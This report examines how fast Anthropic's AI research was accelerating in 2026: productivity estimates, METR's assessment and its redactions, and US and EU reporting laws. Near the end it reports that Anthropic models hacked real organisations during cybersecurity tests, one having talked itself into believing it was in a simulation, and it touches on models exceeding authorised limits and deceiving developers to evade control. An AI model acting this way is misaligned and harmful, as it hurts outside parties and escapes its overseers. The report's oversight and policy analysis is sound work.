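The simplest interpretation is a bottleneck of the kind Amdahl's law describes. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on everything else, and every project needs equal amounts of both. If coding becomes instantaneous, she has 40 hours for everything else and can finish twice as many projects. In general, if coding took up a share β of the job, instantaneous coding can multiply output by at most 1 ÷ (1 − β).

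Kwa noticed that this strict version doesn't fit Anthropic's figure. If every project needs a fixed amount of code, twice as many projects need only twice as much code, and Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much. Kwa therefore assumes that extra code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher might test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test. A standard formula from economics then gives:

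research output = (increase in code)^β

With eight times as much code and β at one half, output rises by a factor of 2.8. Kwa used one half throughout but was unsure of it, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of the job that was coding | Limit if every project needs a fixed amount of code | Kwa's formula with eight times the code |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 4.3 |

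The result depends much less on how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will have moved time to other work and will spend only about 17% of the week coding, so they must code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. If it is a good replacement, they will spend about 83% of the week coding, and a roughly fivefold speedup is enough. Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across this range. A lab could use time records to see which case is closer to the truth.

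This reasoning assumes that the new code is as good as the old and that researchers divide their time sensibly. Conversely, if the strict bottleneck is right, only a doubling of code could have been useful, so most of the eightfold increase is waste.

Kwa considered several reasons the figure might be too high. AI may speed up routine code more than code where mistakes are costly, which would lower the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI code may also be longer. Data from the 2025 trial suggested 1.83 times as many lines, though with wide uncertainty, and correcting for this as well lowers the estimate to about 2. People also use AI to build things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as an elaborate chart of a project's tasks. If AI code was 1.5 times as long and half of it was nearly useless, the eightfold increase would shrink to 2.7, and the basic formula would give 1.6.

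Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent rise. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then climbed to 5.8 and 8 times over the next two quarters. The newer models didn't seem much wordier than the ones before. Kwa estimated the effect of coding agents alone at about 2.5 times, and AI help with other work would raise that figure. This estimate is reasonable, but a lab could easily improve on it by checking a sample of old and new code for length and usefulness.

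### The argument over a fourfold gain

In April 2026, Anthropic published its staff's March estimate of a fourfold gain in output, and the figure started an argument. It appeared in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes how the company tested the model. Anthropic explained that overall progress had sped up by less than fourfold, because testing promising ideas still takes computing power.

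It also reported that staff credited the model with several major research contributions during its first weeks of internal use. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than, or different from, what people had thought, and that some were reliable execution of a person's plan.

Ryan Greenblatt objected, in an article for Redwood Research, that "productivity uplift" could mean very different things:

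- Everyone at the company does everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings.
- The company has four times as many people with the same skills. This is worth less, because some work can't be divided up.
- Last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. This is worth less again if people chose some of those tasks only because AI made them easy.

Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for the first sense is about 1.55. Believing the fourfold figure in that sense would have cut Greenblatt's median estimate of the time until AI could fully automate coding from four years to about 1.3. Anthropic later explained that its poll had asked about output on the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the low-value extras. The company also said many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

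The dispute also concerned how much research labour matters. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times what it had observed, or about fortyfold. Greenblatt thought that about fivefold would be enough, using this estimate:

progress in methods = (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If labour becomes four times as effective and computing power stays the same, methods improve about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better methods and the rest to larger training runs, which more effective labour doesn't affect. Overall progress would then be about 1.75 times as fast.

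The exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. This table applies the formula to Greenblatt's own estimate of uplift, Kwa's estimate and the staff's average:

| Uplift | Overall progress with exponent 0.3 | With 0.55 | With 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Anthropic's fortyfold estimate would require an exponent of about 0.25 in this formula, just below Greenblatt's range. So even if both sides agreed that the uplift was 4, they would still disagree about whether the lab was close to doubling its pace. To settle that, the lab would need evidence of how much its research speeds up when it adds people or chips, rather than a better survey. Past changes in team sizes and computing budgets might provide some of that evidence.

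### From one person's uplift to the company's pace

Converting a staff member's estimate into the lab's acceleration factor takes several steps, and each can go wrong. The numbers in this example are invented, except for Greenblatt's exponent and two-thirds share.

Staff at a lab report finishing tasks four times as fast, but their work is only 2.5 times as valuable, because some of the tasks are new and hardly matter, and because staff overestimate how much time they saved.

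Code now waits for human review, and some teams have gained little from AI. The company as a whole gets the equivalent of twice its former research labour. Averaging each person's uplift would not correctly measure this company-wide gain.

**From labour to better methods.** The lab has no more computing power for experiments than before. With an exponent of 0.55, methods improve about 1.5 times as fast.

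**From better methods to better models.** A third of progress comes from larger training runs, and that third hasn't sped up. Overall progress is about 1.3 times as fast as it would be without AI.

**From AI's contribution to the acceleration factor.** The survey answer of 1.3 is the lab's pace relative to what it would be without AI. The acceleration factor is the lab's pace relative to its own past pace, when it had a different number of staff and chips and easier problems. The same survey answer is therefore compatible with different acceleration factors. If ideas have become harder to find and the lab would have slowed to 80% of its old pace without AI, the factor is about 1.05. If extra chips alone would have raised the pace by 40%, the factor is about 1.8.

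A lab can avoid most of this chain by measuring its progress directly, for instance by tracking how much computing power it needs to reach a given score. The result can still mislead, because a lab could become more efficient just by using an old idea at a larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a study which found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times in runs 30 times larger. Direct measurement also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI, so analysts would still want the chain to check the cause.

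Most of the 14 metrics also record automation that has already happened, and they may give little warning of the most important change. If AI could instantly do 95% of a lab's research work and people had to do the rest, the lab could reach at most 20 times its former output under the bottleneck formula. At 99%, the limit would be 100 times. That four-point rise would hardly show on a chart of automation but would raise the limit fivefold.

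## An outside assessment with inside access: Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) saw many of the measurements that AI labs usually keep private. METR, which is based in Berkeley, California, and tests AI models, reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports and spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data. It calls this a high-access assessment, meaning that outsiders receive internal data and conduct interviews under agreed terms. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the public can't check most of the evidence.

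### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the third version of the company's safety policy, with a new edition planned every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's models, including those only its staff use. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". It worried that very fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries, or lead to catastrophe if the AI systems had dangerous goals of their own. But it thought that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from being able to fully automate research.

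The evidence for this was thin. Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identified several problems with the survey.

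The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Five of the 16 people did not choose it at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. Because Anthropic selected people whose answers implied more risk, the follow-up was likely to move the result only toward lower risk.

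The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Anthropic opened the survey by telling staff that it would use the results to rule a higher danger level in or out, and the questions in the key table were about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR considered these minor problems. It saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations but had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

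METR's more important objection was to the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but AI could speed up research enormously without it. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people chose the overall direction. METR was therefore unsure whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. The objection looks even stronger in hindsight, because by autumn the question was whether progress had doubled at a company where people still led most of the research.

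METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had run its own tests on the model, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a scientific field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report. Public use can't provide the same reassurance about a model that only a company's staff can use.

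The review also took more than two months. METR received confidential material on 6 March, sent Anthropic a draft on 14 April and published the review on its website on 8 May. By then, Anthropic's researchers had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover, since at least March. METR's judgement about Opus 4.6 may well have been right, but Opus 4.6 was no longer the best model inside the company.

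METR recommended that Anthropic word its questions more neutrally, survey more people and allow answers as low as 1%. It also suggested tracking earlier signs of progress, such as improvements in algorithms and spending on different parts of research. A few months later, it examined some data of this kind itself.

### The August report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, which appeared more powerful than Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release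 it. Outsiders who wait for public models could not test such a system.

The public report put the research speedup below a factor of 2, although Anthropic's private central estimate was only just under 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, according to Brinsa, and this is a reasonable criticism.

Anthropic still disclosed a good deal. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he had been sceptical of the reports but came to value them because the company revealed alarming information it did not have to share. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on LessWrong, points out that even the public version showed capabilities growing faster than linearly. A careful reader could therefore see some acceleration but could not tell that Anthropic's private estimate was almost 2.

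### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so the project took roughly half a person-year. They interviewed about 15 employees.

METR also received data that no outsider could reconstruct from public sources. METR lists measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training in each area, and benchmark scores for internal models. Anthropic also shared its analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR used records of headcount and AI use to help check whether more staff or more delegation to AI could explain the change.

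As Lorica notes, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. For those models, it had to rely heavily on figures the company supplied. A dishonest company could have chosen flattering ones, though it would have had to keep them consistent with the computing records, the staffing data and what 15 employees said.

The evaluators were fairly independent. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations and doesn't accept payment for its work. Anthropic did give METR free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR also needed an invitation, and it will need others to repeat the exercise. But its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. When Kwa argued in July that coding agents had more than doubled researchers'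 output at Anthropic, others at METR disagreed. This makes it less likely that the team found acceleration because it expected to.

Anthropic had reasons to favor both high and low estimates of its acceleration. It was preparing to sell shares, and investors like fast progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September asking the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration would support that request. But a high estimate would also suggest that the company had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. An outsider would have trouble telling which way these motives would bias the company's estimate, which is a good reason to want an outside estimate as well.

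### About twice the earlier pace

METR published its assessment on 5 November. Most of the staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. A task is well specified when success is clearly defined, for example when a program must pass a set of tests.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimates, as Bot Mutiny and Lorica report them, depend on which models METR included and how it analysed them:

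| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one year. But an observer who accepts the lowest figure in the table could say that hardly anything has changed, so it matters why the estimates differ.

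The estimated speedup can depend heavily on when the faster period is assumed to have begun. In its April analysis of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that progress became 1.86 times as fast if it placed the bend in the trend at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it placed the bend at the next model, Opus 4.6. The later starting point left so few models after the bend that the large jump to Mythos Preview dominated the result. METR had several more months of data, which reduce the effect of a single jump.

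The figure for all developers is lower and harder to interpret. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speedup. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress and 1.9 may be the better estimate. Researchers could help settle this by testing old and new models from several companies on private tasks that none of them could have trained for.

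Another limitation of METR's results is that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. In METR's tests, public models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. If research increasingly depends on choosing the right question, a doubling on well-specified tasks could overstate how much more useful the models have become to Anthropic's researchers.

### How much of it was AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement very uncertain. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI, the pace would then be 1.2, so AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

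METR more confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power Anthropic uses to train its models, as the cause of the change. This is one of the most valuable results of the assessment because outsiders without the training records would have trouble ruling this out.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. METR itself thought that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. This partly agrees with nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic was benefiting from large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had a year earlier. If both are right, AI's help must have grown as the benefit of reinforcement learning faded, keeping the overall pace high. That could easily have happened, because models were improving quickly and staff were giving them more work. But capability scores would look much the same if reinforcement learning were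 still producing most of the gains.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take this largely on trust. The finding matters a great deal for forecasts such as Benjamin Todd's. He extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and concluded that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. His forecast assumes that the trend continues, and readers would need the redacted analysis to judge whether it will.

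### Why the unreleased models mattered

Scores for later internal models were evidence against the theory that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model, and including the newest models raised the estimate to about 1.9.

The increase looks small, but the later models help show whether it was a one-time jump or a lasting change in pace. Suppose a lab used to gain 15 points a year. If a single excellent model in April put the lab 7 points above its old trend and the pace then returned to normal, the lab would still be 7 points above that trend in October. If the pace had instead doubled the previous October, the lab would be 7.5 points above the old trend in April and 15 points above it by the following October. The two explanations are nearly indistinguishable from the April score alone,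 but by October their predicted scores differ by 8 points.

If the lab keeps its October model internal, the public sees only the earlier scores, on which the theories agree. METR saw the later ones. Outsiders could get the same information months later if the lab released those models, but a model like Model 2 might never come out.

Scores may also understate what a model can do inside a lab. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that companies run their AI with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. The figure is rough, but the point is sensible, because a company can let many copies of a model work on a problem for days. An outsider with the same model could not do the same research.

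### What Anthropic redacted

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that the company had done so, and whether its findings depended heavily on the removed information. It could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. A reader may therefore know that a piece of evidence exists without knowing enough to judge its importance.

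Mowshowitz infers that the index scores are only the part of the case METR could publish, and that the private case is stronger. METR's comments partly support this. It said that key redacted findings had informed its conclusions, but also that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted pages probably contain more reasons to believe in an acceleration, along with plenty of material that specialists would dispute.

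METR's earlier work had far fewer redactions. Anthropic removed nothing from the May review, even though it then had the right to veto publication. METR also published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no further redactions were important to its conclusions. The November assessment examined how efficiently a lab was improving its models, which is close to the lab's most valuable commercial secret. Companies are likely to want to remove more from studies that measure acceleration better.

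### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for accelerated research, which the LessWrong post quotes as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". METR's results can fall above or below this threshold, depending on the comparison.

In August, Anthropic did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By that measure, on the simple reading of METR's numbers, the factor in October would be about 1.7, below the threshold of 2. The wording of the policy suggests a comparison with the company's past pace instead, which gives a factor of about 2. Even that may be too low, because Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI between March 2024 and October 2025. If this had raised the pace by 10%, the factor compared with a time before AI assistance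 would be 2.2.

The statistical uncertainty is larger than any of these differences. The confidence interval for the index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data could not show with much confidence whether Anthropic was above or below 2. A company has to decide in advance how to handle such uncertainty. It will probably react late if it waits for clear evidence of a doubling, but acting as soon as a doubling is plausible means it will sometimes respond to one that hasn't happened.

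METR said only that it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but described the investigation as the work of colleagues. After reading their report and Anthropic's policy, Cotra was more definite, writing that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration."

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers expected speedups as well as observed ones.

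Counting expected speedups is sensible for an early warning because it gives the company more time to prepare. It also allowed Anthropic to accept that it had met the threshold without saying its August statement had been wrong. But outsiders can't check a forecast about models they have never used. METR had seen Anthropic's forecasts for one future model, so it could judge the claim much better than the investors who read the filing.

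Information also reached the public slowly. Anthropic's August report described the situation in mid-July, when METR thinks the company may already have crossed the threshold. The filing came almost four months later. At twice the earlier pace, that delay would cover as much progress as nearly eight months did before.

### Secrecy and the call for a subpoena

The journalist Kelsey Piper has called on Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. He thinks legislators should see the full assessment and learn whatever else the company and its chief executive know. He would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the existing ones were worth accepting if Anthropic would not have allowed the study otherwise.

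Anthropic's reason for secrecy deserves serious consideration, even from people who don't care about its profits. If the company has found a way to train models much more efficiently, publishing it would help every competitor do the same, speeding up the progress the report was meant to warn about. Sharing secrets with an evaluator also creates a security risk. METR disclosed on 31 August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but a lab's security team would still worry about sending training records to a small nonprofit.

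However, the same reason also covers information that is merely embarrassing or commercially useful. Readers can't tell which redactions protect a dangerous method and which protect Anthropic's lead. Anthropic could probably publish more without revealing its methods. For example, it could say how much faster its training efficiency is improving than before, without giving the current level. Competitors would learn from this ratio that there is something worth looking for, but they already know that from METR's headline.

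Open evidence would also let people with different theories test them. Nostalgebraist, for example, had only public scores to work from. With dates for the company's changes in training methods and scores for its internal models, critics could check whether the pace rose with each new method or kept rising between them. METR may have done this check, but half a person-year leaves room for mistakes, and a large group of hostile readers often finds ones that a small team missed.

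A subpoena would give legislators the evidence without necessarily giving it to competitors, since a committee can examine documents in private. It could also cover records that METR never requested. The main danger is that it would punish the company that allowed an outside assessment. If Anthropic were subpoenaed after inviting METR, and a more secretive lab were not, other companies would learn to refuse outside assessments. Congress could avoid this by demanding the same records from every leading lab.

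### Repeating the study at other companies

METR wants studies like this to become more common. In October 2026 it published a proposal for telling people more about the danger that developers lose control of advanced AI. It has also raised about $71 million in commitments, partly to track recursive self-improvement. METR has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If it repeated the Anthropic study at all five twice a year, with the same effort each time, it would need only about five full-time people. The work would be difficult, but a lack of money is unlikely to prevent it.

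The terms have also improved. During the May review, Anthropic could veto publication, and METR said it hoped to limit companies to removing sensitive information. Under an approach METR set out on 14 October, it has the right to tell readers whether a company made redactions and whether they mattered. Readers of the November assessment therefore knew how much had been withheld. Otherwise, they might have assumed the index scores were all the evidence.

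If METR repeated its study every six months with the same questions, it could see whether a lab's pace was still rising, which would be better evidence of a self-accelerating loop than one estimate of 2. Comparing the pace of two labs that adopted the same training methods, when only one gave much of its research to AI, would help identify the cause. Six months is still a long time when progress is fast, so a lab would also need to send METR a few key figures between visits.

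Assessments like this require a company's consent. xAI is not among the partners METR lists, although Elon Musk has said that people there are gradually dropping out of the loop. A company that agrees can still limit what the evaluators see, or not invite them back after an unwelcome result. Outsiders would learn little from a refusal, because a lab making ordinary progress might also refuse in order to protect its methods.

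Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, so a lab that refuses an outside assessment faces little pressure to reconsider. If its internal figures showed that progress had tripled, the lab could deny METR access, and METR could not compel it to cooperate.

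## What labs must report, and what they could be made to report

A lab can refuse access to an evaluator such as METR, but not to an official with a legal right to its records. As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union specifically requires a lab to report that its research has sped up. Existing laws cover safety plans, new releases and accidents. A lab that doubled its pace of research without an accident might not have to report it, though some of these laws could reveal it indirectly.

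California passed the first American law of this kind in September 2025 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026, a notice from the law firm Wiley). Illinois followed in July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The EU has its AI Act. The most detailed U.S. federal proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Congress has not passed.

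| Law | Who reports | What, and to whom | How soon | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations; most duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework and release reports to the public; incidents and summaries of internal risk to the state emergency office | Incidents in 15 days; summaries every three months | The emergency office reviews incident reports; the Attorney General can sue |
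| New York RAISE, from January 2027 | Developers of the same kinds of model, if they develop or operate them in New York | Much the same, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents in 72 hours; summaries every three months | The new office |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large developers | Much the same, with incidents going to the state emergency agency and Attorney General | Incidents in 72 hours | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 |
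| EU AI Act, in force | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | Large models and serious incidents, to the European Commission | Two weeks for a new model; 2 to 15 days for incidents under the code of practice | The Commission's AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Much the same as California, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce | Incidents in 72 hours; summaries every three months | Auditors, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies |

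All three state laws and the federal bill shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger.

### California

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things, none of which is speeding up research: help make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

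The definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow too. Three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawmakers limited some of these categories to actual harm while revising the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which equals about 16 minutes of Anthropic's average revenue in the first half of 2026.

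Companies must publish a report on a new model when they "deploy" it, which means making it available to outsiders for something other than development or testing. A company that keeps a model for its own staff, as Anthropic planned to do with Model 2, never has to publish a report on it.

The state could still learn of a doubling through the company's safety framework. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, so California can fine it for ignoring any threshold for accelerated research that the framework includes. If the framework omits that threshold, the developer has no such obligation.

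The other route is the quarterly summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. If a company's assessment discusses acceleration, the summary may mention it. These summaries go to the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, and the public can't request them. The law allows officials to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. The document most likely to reveal an acceleration could therefore stay within the Center.

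### New York and Illinois

New York's deadline starts when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The final act omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). But it lets the new office make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. California's officials can only recommend that the legislature update the law's main definitions. New York might therefore be able to require figures on the pace of research without passing another law, although a company could challenge such a rule in court.

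Illinois was the first state to require a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The auditor checks whether a company complies with the law and its own framework, so an audit would cover research pace only if the framework did.

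### The European Union

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn of a model while it is still in training. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model before release. The code also lists automating AI research among the model capabilities that signatories should consider as a source of risk, so it addresses self-accelerating research more directly than the American laws do.

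No clause requires a lab to file a report just because its research pace has doubled. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover. If it can use those powers on internal research, it could ask a lab how fast its models are improving.

Whether it can is in dispute. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Its preamble adds that the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A broad reading of these provisions would exempt an unreleased model that does AI research. However, the Act also requires developers to limit systemic risks that stem from a model's "development", and that duty would mean little if all development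 were exempt. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers the tests in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents hacked outside systems. If they are right, it would probably also cover an undisclosed acceleration of AI research.

### Washington

Congress has debated AI reporting for most of 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes one week in June when OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, the White House issued an executive order on AI security, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft law. The representatives introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending in committee. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had a separate draft in September that would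 give the government that power.

The FRONTIER Act copies much of SB 53, including most of its definition of catastrophic risk, so a doubling alone would not require a report. The act does count any loss of control as an incident, even if nobody gets hurt. More importantly, companies with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine internal use, none of which METR had the right to do at Anthropic. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any material limits on what it saw.

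Two details of the bill would weaken it as a warning system. First, only companies with more than $50 million in revenue over three years would have to file the quarterly summaries. A lab that sold nothing and used its models only to build better ones would be exempt, however much it spent. SB 53 has the same gap, with a higher revenue limit. Second, the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If software became eight times as efficient, a model that once needed 2 × 10^26 operations would need only 2.5 × 10^25 and fall outside the law, despite being just as capable.

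The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties in this area, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three state laws as targets. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to this restriction on states and to the lack of a whistleblower channel.

### What a letter obtained

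Legislators can also ask labs directly. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic said the models believed they were in a simulation. By Anthropic's account, nobody was injured and the models weren't deceiving their developer, so SB 53 probably didn't require a report.

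Twenty-two members of the House sent Anthropic 17 questions on 10 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). All were Democrats, then the minority party, so they could not issue a subpoena on their own. They asked for the logs and an account of how each break-in happened. They also asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised limits, and which internal systems would let a compromised model influence the training of its successors.

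Anthropic replied two weeks later, on the deadline. It said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs, that the first break-in had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that it had begun looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It also described how one model had recognised that its action would be an attack if the environment were real, and had then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Casar (2026) complained on 2 September that the company had not released the logs, had not fully answered most of the questions, and had not addressed the one about internal models exceeding their limits. This is Casar's account, and Anthropic might describe its reply more generously.

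None of the 17 questions was about how fast Anthropic's research was progressing. The closest was whether the company would keep pursuing recursive self-improvement before it had better safeguards, and according to Casar, the reply did not address that either.

METR's study at Anthropic began two days after the House members sent their letter. METR saw far more than the legislators did because Anthropic had consented to the study and METR had agreed to let the company redact the results. A reporting law could combine the legislators' independence with the confidentiality METR offered.

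### Proposals to report sooner

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. It recommends that developers "rapidly disclose" to their home governments any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges or grows because of AI-accelerated research, including risks from models used only internally. At the time, the American and British AI institutes tested models only before release and could not track internal ones. The paper suggests testing internal models continuously and interviewing or surveying technical staff.

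They wanted this disclosure in place by the time AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power of current leading training runs. A lab could double its pace of research well before reaching this very high threshold, and even then it would report a dangerous capability rather than the faster pace.

The lower threshold proposed by Clymer and colleagues, at which agents automate most internal research, is closer to what an observer could test. A lab crosses it when losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Suppose AI lets 100 people do the work of 250. Without AI, the lab would have the output of 100 people. With AI but half the staff, it would have the output of 125, so it has crossed the threshold. In this simple version, a lab crosses the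 threshold when its uplift from AI exceeds 2. Anthropic was past that point in 2026 if Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 is right, but not if Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 is. Clymer and colleagues attached only internal safeguards to this threshold, and they described both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

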